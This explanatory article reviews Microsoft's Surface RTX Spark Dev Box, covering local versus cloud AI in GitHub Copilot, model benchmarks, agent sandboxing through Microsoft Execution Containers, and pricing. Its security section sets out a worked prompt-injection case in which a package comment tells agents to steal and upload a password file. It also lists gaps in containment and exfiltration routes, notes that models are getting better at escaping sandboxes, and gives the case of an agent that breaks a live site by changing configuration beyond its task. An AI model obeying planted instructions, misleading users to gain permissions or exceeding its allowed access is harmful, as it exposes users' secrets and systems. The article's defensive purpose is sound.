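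Even on those laptops the software is unfinished. Canonical recommends it only for experiments and advises users to keep Windows installed alongside it. Users have to update the laptop's firmware from Windows and turn off disk encryption before installing Ubuntu from a USB drive. *NVIDIA RTX Spark laptops can now run Ubuntu (experimentally)* (Sneddon, 2026) reports that sleep mode is unreliable and that the system reserves half the memory for the graphics processor unless the user runs a script to change it. NVIDIA warns that some hardware and programs will not work, and has not set an end date for the test phase.

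A determined owner may still get Linux running on the Dev Box. Pfeiffer had Arch Linux working on the ASUS laptop three days after it went on sale, with 116 GiB of memory available to both ordinary programs and CUDA. But Pfeiffer maintains packages for Arch Linux, and had to correct the firmware tables that describe the laptop's hardware, patch the keyboard driver and add a sound driver. Those tables differ between models, so the corrections would not carry over unchanged to the Dev Box.

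Linux should be easier to support on a desktop than on a laptop in some ways, because there is no built-in keyboard, screen or battery. But the Dev Box is a secured-core PC, which normally won't start Linux until the owner changes a security setting in the firmware. Until someone has tried running Linux on it without Windows, a DGX Spark is the safer choice for anyone who needs that setup. The Dev Box makes more sense for developers who also want Windows and can accept WSL 2 for their Linux tools.

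## Which AI work does Microsoft want to move from the cloud to the PC?

Microsoft wants PCs to take over AI agents' routine work, such as summaries and small code edits, so that developers pay for the strongest cloud models only when a problem needs them. The models that fit on a Dev Box are probably good enough for much of this work. But Microsoft claims only that GitHub Copilot can move "up to 20%" of workloads off the cloud, and doesn't explain what the 20% measures.

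### The argument from Build

At Build, Microsoft argued that agents need computing power continuously, so cloud costs rise as developers rely more on agents. It proposed that "frontier models tackle frontier problems, while everything else runs locally at scale". Frontier models are the most capable models available at the time. Microsoft's slogan for the local work is "unmetered intelligence", meaning that the PC's owner pays no per-token fee.

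The timing of the announcement suited the case for moving AI work to the PC. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had switched Copilot to usage-based billing the day before, on 1 June, according to VibecodedThis's *Microsoft Ships Its First Copilot-Native Model*. Thurrott's *Hybrid AI Agents, Orchestration, and the Real Reason Microsoft is Fixing Windows* (2026) also pointed to rising cloud costs and improving local models, and described coordinating cloud and local AI as the real subject of the conference.

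The analyst Milanesi (2026), in *The PC Built for Agents*, objected that unmetered intelligence still costs money because the owner has to buy the hardware. That is correct, so the saving depends on how much the owner uses the machine. Local computing also limits output. At 40 tokens per second, roughly the speed of gpt-oss-120b on this hardware, a computer that handles one request at a time can write at most 3.5 million tokens a day. A cloud customer who needs more can start more agents.

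### From ordinary PCs to DGX Station

Microsoft presents the Dev Box as one step in a range of computers, each able to run larger models than the last.

| Computer | Memory | Largest model Microsoft mentions |
|---|---:|---|
| Ordinary Windows 11 PC | varies | Aion 1.0 Instruct, a small text model |
| "Capable" Windows 11 PC | varies | Aion 1.0 Plan, 14 billion parameters |
| Surface RTX Spark Dev Box | 128 GB | somewhat over 120 billion parameters |
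| DGX Station for Windows | 748 GB | about 1 trillion parameters |

Microsoft puts the Dev Box in the same class as workstations with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395, and the largest version of Surface Laptop Ultra has as much memory as the Dev Box.

DGX Station for Windows uses Nvidia's GB300, a data-centre chip package. The Chinese technology site 智东西's *首款RTX Spark电脑，开卖！可跑1200亿参数大模型* (2026) lists it with 20 petaflops of 4-bit computing, 20 times the Dev Box's theoretical peak, and nearly six times the Dev Box's memory. Dell and HP will build the machines, with both versions due by the end of 2026. The claim that it can run trillion-parameter models is plausible, since such a model takes about 560 GB at 4.5 bits per parameter, though it would not fit in memory at 8 bits.

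### The Aion models

Aion 1.0 Instruct is Microsoft's successor to the small language model already in Windows. Microsoft describes it as smaller and faster than the old model but doesn't give its number of parameters. It handles everyday tasks such as summarizing text, rewriting text and interpreting users' requests. In June, Microsoft offered it as a preview in test versions of the Edge browser and promised to publish the weights in July on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

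Aion 1.0 Plan, the more relevant model for agents, has 14 billion parameters and a context window of 32,000 tokens. Microsoft trained it to reason and call tools. An app could use it to manage files or direct several sub-agents without contacting a server. In June, Microsoft planned to include it in Windows on capable PCs "in the coming months".

It is unclear whether Aion 1.0 Plan has reached ordinary Windows users since then. By mid-November, Microsoft listed only Aion 1.0 Instruct among the Dev Box's local models, and said it could do the tool calling that the June announcement had attributed to Plan. Neither model appears in 智东西's list of the main Windows announcements on 7 October.

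Even after its release, Plan will matter less on a Dev Box than on a cheaper PC. At 4.5 bits per parameter it needs about 8 GB of memory, so it could run beside a much larger model. But its 32,000-token context window holds only about 24,000 English words, and a coding agent can fill that by reading a few long source files. The Aion models are more useful to companies that sell Windows software, since those companies can call a model that Windows supplies instead of packaging their own. Windows downloads these models only when an app requests one.

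Microsoft also plans to give Copilot, its general assistant, access to local models and to files on the PC. 智东西 reports that these features will come first to Copilot+ PCs, Microsoft's category of computers with a fast neural processing unit. The Dev Box probably has no such unit, so it may not get these features, even though it is far more powerful than most PCs that will.

### How does GitHub Copilot divide the work?

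GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant, gained support for local models in stages. In April, GitHub let users of Copilot CLI, the command-line version, connect their own models, according to *Copilot CLI now supports BYOK and local models* (GitHub, 2026). Users run a model in a program such as Ollama or vLLM and change a few settings so that Copilot sends its requests there. This works even on a computer with no outside connection.

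ElBruno (2026), in *running github copilot cli offline with local models gpu edition*, tried this with Qwen3.6 35B, a mixture-of-experts model that would fit easily on a Dev Box. The developer found the setup practical enough to advance a real software project, as long as each step was small and a person checked the result. That is useful, but it falls short of an agent working alone overnight.

In June, Microsoft announced a mixed approach for the command /fleet, which splits a job among several agents:

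1. The main agent, which uses a cloud model, turns the developer's request into a plan with separate tasks.
2. It estimates how difficult each task is.
3. It sends the tasks that suit the local model's size and ability to sub-agents on the PC, and keeps the others in the cloud.

On 7 October, Microsoft promised that GitHub Copilot would choose between local and cloud models automatically by the end of the month, starting on RTX Spark PCs (Nikoletich and Schaefer, 2026, *Bringing local models and sandboxed tools to Windows and GitHub Copilot*). Users can leave the choice to Copilot's Auto mode or insist on a local model (송, 2026, *깃허브 코파일럿, 윈도우서 로컬 모델 쓴다…기기용이 터미널 평가서 클라우드판 앞질렀다*). Those who insist on a local model can use Microsoft's own through Windows ML or connect any local server that accepts requests in OpenAI's format (IT之家, 2026, *微软宣布Copilot混合推理架构*). It is unclear whether GitHub released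 the automatic version on time.

Choosing the right model for a task is hard because how difficult the task looks is a poor guide. GitHub's *Getting more from each token* describes how the company trained the router behind Auto on cases where models' results differ, instead of labelling tasks as easy or hard. For example, renaming a function in 40 files is a lot of work, but a weak model may do it as well as a strong one. A timing bug may need only a one-line fix that the weak model never finds.

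Switching models in the middle of a job also causes a delay, because the new model cannot use the old model's KV cache (its stored calculations about earlier text) and has to read the whole conversation from the beginning. 송 reports that Microsoft's local coding model reads about 770 tokens per second when the context is 128,000 tokens long. At that speed, it would need nearly three minutes to read a conversation of that length. Auto therefore takes the state of the cache into account. The delay also makes /fleet a sensible design, since a sub-agent with a small new task has little to read.

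Using a local model in Copilot does not by itself keep code private. Song notes that selecting one does not take Copilot offline, and that with /fleet the request goes to a cloud model before any local model. A company that wants the privacy Microsoft advertises has to set up Copilot to work fully offline or use another program.

### 20% of what?

The Dev Box's product page says that Copilot's routing "can offload up to 20% of workloads" using two models, which it lists as MAI-1-Code-Flash and Nemotron-3-Super. Microsoft does not define a workload or describe a test. The 20% could be a share of tasks, requests, tokens or money, and these shares can differ widely.

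If it means tasks, the effect on the bill is

saving = share of tasks moved × cost of a moved task ÷ cost of an average task.

When the moved tasks cost as much as the average, moving 20% of them saves 20%. But a good router moves the easiest tasks, which tend to be short and which Copilot could have given to a cheap cloud model anyway. If they use half as many tokens as the average task, at a quarter of the price per token, the saving is

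20% × 0.5 × 0.25 = 2.5%.

Cloud prices also keep falling. In August, GitHub (2026) introduced MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, a Microsoft model for lightweight coding work, at a list price 73% below its predecessor's. A developer who moves work from this model to a PC therefore saves about a quarter as much per token as they would have with its predecessor.

The names in the claim raise further doubts. The claim misorders the name of Microsoft's coding model, which Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) gives as MAI-Code-1-Flash. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) scheduled the model's removal from Copilot for 10 September, but the product page still named it more than two months later. The 20% figure may therefore date from before Microsoft had the local model it now promotes.

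It is also unclear which model runs where. Nvidia offers Nemotron 3 Super for download, and at 83 GB it fits on the Dev Box. Microsoft AI introduced MAI-Code-1-Flash for use through Copilot, which at that time meant in the cloud. Microsoft could mean that both models run on the PC, or that Copilot sends some work to Nemotron on the PC and some to a cheap Microsoft model in the cloud. The first is more likely, because Microsoft released a local version of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash in October. That version takes 53 GB, so the two models together would need at least 136 GB and would not fit in memory at the same time. Copilot would have to use only one of them or keep swapping them, loading tens of gigabytes from the drive each time.

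Even if the 20% figure is accurate, the cloud still handles at least four-fifths of Copilot's work, so local models are doing much less than the "everything else" in Microsoft's argument at Build.

### How good are the models that fit?

Open-weight models as a group are close to the best closed ones. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), put the gap at about three months for the leading one, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot. But that model is probably much too large for a Dev Box. 智东西 gives an earlier version, Kimi K2.6, as an example of the trillion-parameter class that needs a DGX Station. If the new one is as large, fitting it into 112 GB would leave

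112 × 8 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.9 bits per parameter,

which is less than current quantization methods can manage without serious damage. A Dev Box owner has to look further down the list.

The best evidence on a model that does fit comes from Microsoft itself. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash is a mixture-of-experts model with 137 billion parameters, of which it uses 6.8 billion for each token. For the local version, Microsoft cut the parameters to an average of about 3.3 bits and added speculative decoding. 송 reports the results of Microsoft's tests on 5 October:

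| Test | Cloud version | Local version | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-Bench Verified, 500 tasks | 72.6% | 70.8% | 32.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, 89 tasks | 62.9% | 66.3% | 23.6% |

SWE-Bench Verified measures how well a model fixes problems that users reported in open-source Python projects, with the projects' own tests used to check each fix. Terminal-Bench measures how well an agent completes tasks through a command line.

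The local version kept nearly all of the cloud version's ability, even though it is about 80% smaller. It solved nine fewer of the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench Verified. The Korean headline is about the local version's win on Terminal-Bench, but the margin was three tasks out of 89, which could easily be chance.

The comparison with gpt-oss-120b is less convincing. OpenAI's model card lists a score of 62.4% on SWE-Bench Verified for that model at its highest reasoning setting, nearly twice Microsoft's result. Microsoft tested a version that Unsloth had converted for llama.cpp, and Microsoft may have used a lower reasoning setting or an agent program that did not suit the model. Microsoft AI designed the MAI-Code family to work with Copilot's tools, which could also have given its own model an advantage. Ivanov's tests also suggest that gpt-oss-120b is better at programming than Microsoft's table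 implies. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash is probably still the stronger model, but by a much smaller margin.

The model is also practical on this hardware. With a context of 256,000 tokens, its memory use peaked at 75.5 GB, which leaves room for other programs. IT之家 reports that it generated 40 to 63 tokens per second on a Surface Laptop Ultra, depending on the length of the prompt. It should run at about the same speed on the Dev Box. The main delay is in processing long prompts, which took more than a minute for 64,000 tokens.

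Other models depend on even heavier compression. At the October event, Microsoft showed DeepSeek-V4 Flash, a Chinese model with 284 billion parameters, compressed to 1.6 bits per parameter and 60 GB. According to 智东西, Microsoft claimed that it beats GPT-5 in basic coding and reasoning tests. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, so the claim would put a desktop PC about 14 months behind the frontier. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI similarly found that models small enough for one high-end gaming card caught up with the frontier within about a year. Neither estimate is precise, and developers can tune small models to do well on popular tests. Ivanov's good results with DeepSeek-V4 Flash came from a larger, less compressed version.

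Better compression also helps computers with less memory than the Dev Box. Nvidia is preparing a Nemotron model with more than 70 billion parameters that needs slightly more than 20 GB at 2 bits per parameter. The model would fit on a single RTX 5090 graphics card, which reads its memory more than six times as fast as a DGX Spark. If models keep shrinking like this, fewer developers will need 128 GB of memory.

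A model that is a year behind can summarize a file or write a simple test well. The gap matters more in long jobs, because errors accumulate. Suppose an agent needs 50 steps in a row to go right and cannot recover from a mistake. A model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time finishes 78% of such jobs, while one at 98% finishes 36%. Real agents notice and repair some mistakes, so the true difference is smaller. Microsoft notes that a tiny error in code can produce a wrong name or a broken tool call, and recommends judging models compressed by quantization on the tasks they complete.

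The cloud models are also advancing. On 17 November, less than six weeks after Microsoft announced its local coding model, GitHub (2026) added a newer generation of cloud model, MAI Code 2, to Copilot. It is meant for complex work such as deep debugging and changes across many files, and a lighter version is meant for routine edits.

### Do customers want it, and what does Microsoft gain?

Microsoft has tried to sell local AI before. Mary Jo Foley of the research firm Directions on Microsoft wrote during Build that Microsoft had been "largely failing" to get customers excited about it, even though it could cut their cloud costs. Her main example is Recall, a searchable record of everything on the screen, which Microsoft intended as a reason to buy a Copilot+ PC. Security experts criticized Recall, the effort stalled, and Microsoft backed away from its Copilot+ campaign in late 2024.

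At the October event, Microsoft said that more than 40% of commercial laptops are now Copilot+ PCs and that these computers run over 2 trillion local inferences a month, according to 智东西. But the examples it gave were search, images and video calls, so the total is weak evidence that people want to run language models on their PCs. If each video frame counts as one inference, a one-hour call at 30 frames per second involves 108,000 inferences, and fewer than 20 million hours of calls would account for the entire monthly total.

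Developers are a more promising market than office workers, because they see the cost of each token and can judge a model's output themselves. Milanesi expects the clearest early benefit in large companies, where token costs are now significant. But she warns that IT departments were slow to adopt Qualcomm's Arm PCs even after successful trials. Forrester's *Microsoft Build 2026* still considers the cloud "king", but advises companies to explore small models and evaluate local hardware.

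GitHub also sells a way to save money without buying a new computer. On 28 October, GitHub (2026) released Copilot Fusion, which picks models for each task and can combine several. In *GitHub Copilot Fusion mixes models to achieve near-Opus 5.5 coding performance*, Franzen (2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compared its highest setting with Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. Copilot Fusion cost $5.59 per task on average, compared with $11.42 for Claude Code, and scored only two points lower. That 51% saving is measured against an expensive alternative and cannot be compared directly with Microsoft's 20%, but Copilot Fusion is worth trying before buying hardware if a developer mainly wants a smaller bill.

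Microsoft earns money whether customers run AI in the cloud or on a PC, since it sells cloud computing and Copilot subscriptions as well as Windows and Surface computers. This gives it a reason to recommend using both. A customer who follows this advice buys a $5,999.99 computer and continues to pay for Copilot. Local inference may also reduce the load on GitHub's servers, because the customer supplies the hardware and electricity for part of the work.

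These points don't refute the technical argument. A Dev Box owner can also bypass Copilot's routing and use llama.cpp to run any open-weight model that fits in memory. The share of work that stays on the PC then depends on the owner's tasks and patience.

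## What limits an agent running on the machine?

Very little limits an agent by default. It normally has the same permissions as the person who started it, whether its model runs on the Dev Box or in a data centre. Microsoft addresses this with Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a software layer that restricts which files, networks and tools an agent can reach, but only if the agent's developer uses it. For example, MXC can keep a coding agent away from files and websites unrelated to its task. The agent can still do damage with anything it is allowed to reach.

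### Why is a local agent a risk?

The risk is that the agent's controlling program runs the model's commands under the developer's own account. That account can usually read the browser's saved logins, the keys to company servers and every project on the disk. It can also send data over the internet.

An agent can do damage by mistake, without any attacker involved. Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of an agent updating a website. The agent needs to edit the site's files and may need to read the live server's configuration to see how the site works. It could then change the configuration because that seems the fastest way to finish, and break the live site.

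Attackers can also use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page, a bug report or a comment in downloaded code. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's text as one sequence of tokens, and it can mistake the second for the first. Training reduces such mistakes without eliminating them. If a model ignored 99% of hostile instructions and met 100 of them, the chance that it obeyed at least one would be

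1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

assuming that each attempt was independent. Running the model locally does not help with this. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) promises that Defender, the antivirus program in Windows, protects against prompt injection in real time, but gives no detection rate.

A person could approve every command an agent runs. In September 2025, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had no sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs) on Windows. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that users had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or give the agent full access. Someone who has to confirm hundreds of harmless commands will probably stop reading them.

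### How does MXC work?

The developer of an agent writes a policy, a structured text file that lists what a piece of code may use. Spcnet.it's *Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC)* (2026) describes rules in three areas:

- **Files:** folders that the code may read, folders that it may also change, and folders that it may not open.
- **Network:** whether to allow outgoing connections by default, and any exceptions.
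- **User interface:** access to the clipboard, the display and other programs' windows.

The agent's controlling program then passes a command to MXC along with the policy. MXC translates the policy into the operating system's own controls and starts the command inside a container. MXC works on Windows, Linux and macOS, and Microsoft publishes its source code. Developers can call it from Rust, .NET or Node.js programs.

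On Windows, the default is a process container. It builds on AppContainer, an older Windows feature that gives a program its own identity in addition to the user's. Windows lets the program open a file only if both identities have permission, so the program has less access than the person who started it. The access policy stays outside the container, so code inside cannot grant itself more access.

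A developer can also use different policies for different steps. For example, an agent might have network access while it downloads a software package but not while it runs the package for the first time. Pavan Davuluri, Microsoft's head of Windows, argued at the October event that containment needs to change with every prompt and tool call, according to *Microsoft Touts ‘Hybrid Intelligence,’ Agent Security Push And New AI PCs* (Millward, 2026).

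Writing a good policy takes some work, because it has to protect the machine without stopping the agent from doing its job. MXC has an audit mode that records everything a program tries to use, so the developer can base the policy on that record. But audit mode turns the protection off, so it is safe only for code the developer already trusts.

### Example: an agent tries to read a password file

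Suppose a developer asks an agent on a Dev Box to fix a bug in an online shop. The policy lets the agent read and change files in the shop's project folder, run the programs it needs to build the shop, and connect to one website to download software packages. One downloaded package contains a comment telling AI agents to open a password file in the user's Documents folder and upload it to another site.

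1. The model reads the comment, mistakes it for part of the task and outputs a command to print the file.
2. The controlling program passes the command to MXC, which runs it in a process container.
3. The command asks Windows to open the file. The developer's account has permission, but the container does not, so Windows refuses.
4. The controlling program adds the error message to the model's context. The model may try again with a different program, but that program runs in the same container and fails in the same way.
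5. The agent gives up, finds another way to do its real task or asks for access.

Even if the agent had found the passwords somewhere else, the network rule would block the connection to the attacker's site.

Letting agents request permissions creates a weak point. According to Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, agents will be able to explain that they lack a permission and ask the user or an administrator for help. The model writes that explanation, so a hijacked agent could give a convincing reason for needing a password file. If the user approves the request, the permission limit no longer protects the file.

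The example also depends on the agent opening files only from inside the container. Developers can use MXC to contain a whole agent, or only its tools, its plug-ins or the code that its model writes. Microsoft wrote in June that GitHub Copilot's command-line version uses MXC for code that the model generates. If an agent's controlling program runs outside the container and has its own function for reading files, MXC does not check what that function opens. Two agents that "support MXC" may therefore offer quite different protection.

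A local model has one security advantage here, which is that a fully local agent can work without internet access if its task allows. An agent with a cloud model needs a connection to the model's provider.

### From process containers to cloud PCs

Process isolation is quick and uses few resources, which suits a coding agent that runs many short commands. But the code still runs in the user's session, alongside their other programs.

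Session isolation gives the agent a separate Windows account with its own desktop, clipboard and input, so the agent cannot type into the user's windows or put a fake password prompt on the user's screen. Microsoft recommends it for agents that run for a long time or start many programs. The first version of session isolation supports only sessions that nobody interacts with.

Neither method gives the agent its own kernel, so a bug in the Windows kernel could let hostile code escape. A micro-VM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Hostile code would also have to break through the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart, to escape from one. Microsoft justifies the extra barrier with research showing that language models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes.

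The strongest way to isolate an agent is to run it on a different computer. With Windows 365 for Agents, the agent works on a Windows PC in Microsoft's cloud, and a company can discard that PC if something goes wrong. However, the agent's files are then in a data centre, which removes much of the reason to own a Dev Box.

| Type | Where the agent's code runs | June 2026 | After 7 October |
|---|---|---|---|
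| Process isolation | Restricted process in the user's session | Early preview | Generally available |
| Session isolation | Separate Windows account and session | Early preview | Available, possibly as an experiment |
| Micro-VM | Small virtual machine | Planned, with experimental code | Experimental |
| Cloud PC | Windows PC in a data centre | Generally available, without MXC | Generally available |

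Microsoft was due to release previews of process and session isolation to members of its Windows testing programme shortly after Build. It also planned Linux containers through WSL and a connection between MXC and its cloud PCs. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) lists WSL containers among the October options, but it is unclear whether they are still experimental.

### How far can developers trust it?

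In June, Microsoft warned on MXC's GitHub page that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently", and disclosed that some of the policies MXC generated gave code more access than they should. The Windows version could not yet block a list of specific folders. It also could not limit connections to particular websites by itself, so the password example would have needed extra software to enforce its network rule.

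Microsoft released version 1.0 of MXC on 7 October. *Windows, Surface And RTX Spark Event* (Chiappetta and Killian, 2026) described this as its move out of beta. General availability means that Microsoft considers the software ready for normal use, not that its security has been certified. CodeReport Global notes that the claims about enforcement come from Microsoft itself. The site advises developers to test file and network rules on the exact system they will use, because container types do not all support the same rules.

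The process container needs Windows 11 version 24H2 or later, which a new Dev Box should have. MXC also runs on other Windows 11 PCs, so it is not a reason to choose the Dev Box.

WSL 2 runs Linux in a virtual machine, but it does not replace MXC. By default, it gives Linux programs access to the Windows drives with the user's permissions, so an agent in an ordinary WSL 2 window can read the same password file in the Documents folder. A developer who uses Linux tools on the Dev Box needs to turn off that access or run the agent in a container there too.

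### Which agents use it?

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that can keep running in the background and act without a new instruction each time. It is riskier than a coding agent that someone watches, because it may read messages and web pages for days with nobody checking the results. Its creator informally approached Microsoft about working together, and OpenClaw became a test case for Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), according to Petri's *How Microsoft Execution Containers Define Boundaries for AI Agents*.

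OpenClaw has a gateway, which handles messages and conversations, and a node, which carries out actions on a particular computer. Microsoft says both run in containment on Windows. Users can set them up through a companion app.

Nvidia's OpenShell is a package for running always-on agents under restrictions. On Windows it uses MXC to enforce these restrictions, so developers can adopt OpenShell instead of working with MXC directly. Microsoft announced in May that OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, a similar agent from Nous Research, would use OpenShell in their Windows apps.

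By October, products that supported MXC included OpenClaw, OpenShell, GitHub Copilot, Codex and LM Studio. Millward listed Hermes Agent and Anthropic's Claude Code among those yet to add support. Windows does not automatically put every agent in a container, so anyone installing an agent on a Dev Box should check whether that agent uses MXC.

### Agent identities and company control

If an agent deletes a file or opens a customer database through a developer's account, the company's records may name only the developer. Microsoft therefore designed an Agent ID, separate from the user's ID, so that administrators can tell which actions were the agent's. The ID can be local to the PC or come from Entra, Microsoft's account system for organisations.

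Session isolation makes it fairly simple to identify the agent separately from its user, because the agent already has its own Windows account. A coding agent usually works in the developer's session, so Windows has to label the agent's processes instead, as Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes. A separate identity lets a company give the agent fewer permissions than its user has and later investigate what the agent did, but it does not block anything by itself.

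Agent 365 is Microsoft's system for finding, monitoring and controlling a company's agents. It launched in May, and its support for agents on Windows PCs started with OpenClaw. Microsoft plans to connect it to MXC through Intune, the service many companies use to manage their computers. An administrator could then require every coding agent to run in a container without access to certain folders, whatever the developer preferred.

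Agent 365's control of MXC containers is late. In June, Microsoft promised a preview of the connection between the two for July, but on 7 October it still described this control, and Entra identities for local agents, as coming "soon". Spcnet.it still listed both as future features on 26 October. The Dev Box works with Intune and Entra for ordinary device management, as Microsoft stressed when it announced the machine, but a company that wants to enforce MXC rules on all its developers' PCs may have to wait or write its own tools.

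### What can containment not prevent?

A container limits where an agent can act, but it doesn't ensure that the agent acts sensibly there. In the example, the agent has permission to change the shop's project folder, so it can delete the whole project or add a security hole to the payment page. If the developer keeps a database password in that folder, as many do, the agent can read it.

A hijacked agent can also send data out through a permitted website. Suppose the policy allows GitHub, where developers store and share code. A simple website rule does not distinguish the developer's repository from an attacker's, so an agent with a suitable login could upload the project to the attacker's repository. A site that only allows downloads is safer, although the address of a requested page can still carry a small amount of stolen data.

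According to CodeReport Global, MXC also cannot control what a logged-in account may change on GitHub or a cloud service. If an agent has a key that can delete a company's servers, and a connection to the service, its local container does little to protect those servers. The developer has to limit the key itself, for example by making it read-only.

An agent in a container can also cause harm later by writing a malicious command into the project's build script. If the developer then runs the script in an ordinary terminal, the command runs with all of the developer's permissions.

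The best defence is to give the agent a disposable copy of the project with no real passwords in it, block network access by default, and review the agent's changes before running them elsewhere. These steps take more effort than turning on MXC, but without them the container mainly protects the rest of the computer.

### Secured-core hardware and disk encryption

The Dev Box is a secured-core PC, meaning its hardware and firmware meet Microsoft's stricter rules for protecting Windows. Secure Boot checks the startup software each time the computer starts, which makes it harder for an attacker to install software that loads before Windows. Memory integrity makes it harder to run unauthorised code in the kernel. This gives a process container some indirect protection, since taking over the kernel is one way to escape the container.

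BitLocker, the Windows disk encryption, protects files if someone steals the computer. It does not restrict an agent, because Windows decrypts files for any program with permission to read them. Microsoft promised a version for new devices from spring 2026 that moves the encryption work from the main processor to dedicated hardware. If RTX Spark supports this, which is unclear, loading a 65 GB model from an encrypted drive should take less processor time.

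### What does running locally do for privacy?

Microsoft argues that keeping prompts and code on the machine makes it easier for organisations to follow their own rules about where data may go. For example, a company may not be allowed to send medical records, details of unreleased products or a client's source code to an outside AI provider.

The privacy benefit depends on the whole agent, not just the model. A local agent may still put confidential details into a web search or a crash report, and blocking its network access is the surest way to stop that. The agent may also save its conversations to disk, including any passwords they contain. A company that uses Agent 365 can monitor its employees' agents even when no AI provider can.

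The lack of an outside provider is also a drawback, because nobody else monitors an open-weight model running offline. A cloud provider can check requests for signs of misuse and suspend an account, and it might notice that someone has hijacked an agent. Without that monitoring, an owner can use the model for harmful work unobserved, and an honest owner has to notice a misbehaving agent without help. A company can keep its own records and have someone review them, but a developer working alone would have to read the agent's logs, preferably ones stored where the agent cannot change them.

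## Is it worth $6,000?

The Dev Box probably isn't worth $6,000 for most people who only want to run an open-weight model. Cloud providers charge so little for these models that it could take years of heavy use to pay for itself. It makes more sense for developers who would otherwise rent a graphics processor all day, or whose data must stay in the building. It is still one of the cheapest Nvidia machines with 128 GB of memory.

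### What does the price include?

The $5,999.99 price covers the computer, its 128 GB of memory, a 2 TB drive and Windows 11 Pro. Microsoft sells the monitor and keyboard separately. Most of the preinstalled programming tools are free on any PC, but heavy use of GitHub Copilot requires a paid subscription. The US price excludes sales tax, which would add $480 at a rate of 8%.

Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026) found the machine in stock at Microsoft's US store on 28 November, so pre-orders seem to have ended by then.

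### Why does it cost more than expected?

Microsoft gave no price in June, as Freedman noted, so reporters had to guess from similar machines. Engadget's *Microsoft's Surface RTX Spark Dev Box will handle tougher AI workloads* called the Dev Box Microsoft's answer to AMD's Ryzen AI Halo and Nvidia's DGX Spark, and listed both at "a whopping $3,999".

That price was already slightly out of date for DGX Spark. Nvidia had raised it to $4,699 in February because memory was scarce, according to *Le DGX Spark descend à 64 Go* (Gavois, 2026), though some buyers could still find one for close to $3,999 in September. At the start of October, the price rose to $6,995, 75% above the launch price, according to *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* (Funk, 2026). Microsoft announced the price of the Dev Box five days later.

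Gavois blames the AI boom for the shortage. Graphics processors in data centres use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which earns memory makers more than ordinary memory does. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have therefore moved production to HBM, and Nvidia's demand for it has made its own desktop computers more expensive.

At current retail prices, 128 GB of memory would cost between $3,200 and $4,000, more than half the price of a Dev Box. Nvidia's partners sell a DGX Spark with 64 GB for $4,999. The 128 GB version costs $1,996 more, or $31 per extra gigabyte, though part of that probably pays for a larger drive. Apple charges $4,000 to raise a Mac Studio from 96 GB to 256 GB, or $25 per extra gigabyte. Both rates include the seller's profit, so Microsoft's own cost is lower.

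Microsoft does not appear to have explained its price, and memory alone can't account for it. The Chinese company GMKtec sells a small AMD desktop with 128 GB of memory and a 2 TB drive for $3,649.99. The $2,350 gap must come from other differences, such as Nvidia's chip, the aluminium case and the companies' profit margins. GMKtec may also have bought its memory before prices rose.

Waiting for a lower price is risky. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* that Nvidia's biggest customers expected to pay more for servers from early 2027, again because of memory.

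### How does it compare with other machines?

Voltgrid News checked the prices of the Dev Box and the Dell, ASUS and GMKtec machines in the makers' US stores on 28 November. The other prices are older.

| Machine | Price | Memory | Bandwidth | System |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Surface RTX Spark Dev Box | $5,999.99 | 128 GB | 270–300 GB/s (estimate) | Windows |
| Dell Creator Edition Desktop, RTX Spark | $7,590 | 128 GB | 270–300 GB/s (estimate) | Windows |
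| Surface Laptop Ultra, RTX Spark | from $2,600 | up to 128 GB | 270–300 GB/s (estimate) | Windows |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | $6,995 (October) | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | Linux |
| ASUS Ascent GX10, GB10 | $5,999, sold out | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | Linux |
| GMKtec EVO-X2, AMD | $3,649.99 | 128 GB | 256 GB/s | Windows or Linux |
| AMD Ryzen AI Halo | $3,999 (June) | 128 GB | 256 GB/s | Windows or Linux |
| Mac Studio, M5 Max | from $2,499 (August) | up to 128 GB | up to 614 GB/s | macOS |
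| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | $5,499 (August) | 96 GB | about 1,230 GB/s (estimate) | macOS |
| RTX Pro 6000 card, without a PC | about $8,500 (2025) | 96 GB | 1,792 GB/s | Windows or Linux |

**Other Nvidia machines.** The Dev Box costs $1,590 less than Dell's RTX Spark desktop with the same memory and storage. Dell's GB10 machine costs only $311 more than its RTX Spark desktop, so a buyer can choose between those two mainly by operating system. The GB10 machines support Linux and have a fast network adapter for linking two of them. ASUS's GB10 machine would match Microsoft's price, but it has half the storage and had sold out.

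TechSpot's *Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra starts at $2,600, running Nvidia's RTX Spark chip* (2026) gives the price of the cheapest laptop, not the 128 GB version. At current memory prices, the 128 GB version may well cost as much as the Dev Box, but it would still be better value for someone who also needs a laptop. It includes a screen and keyboard and should be only slightly slower.

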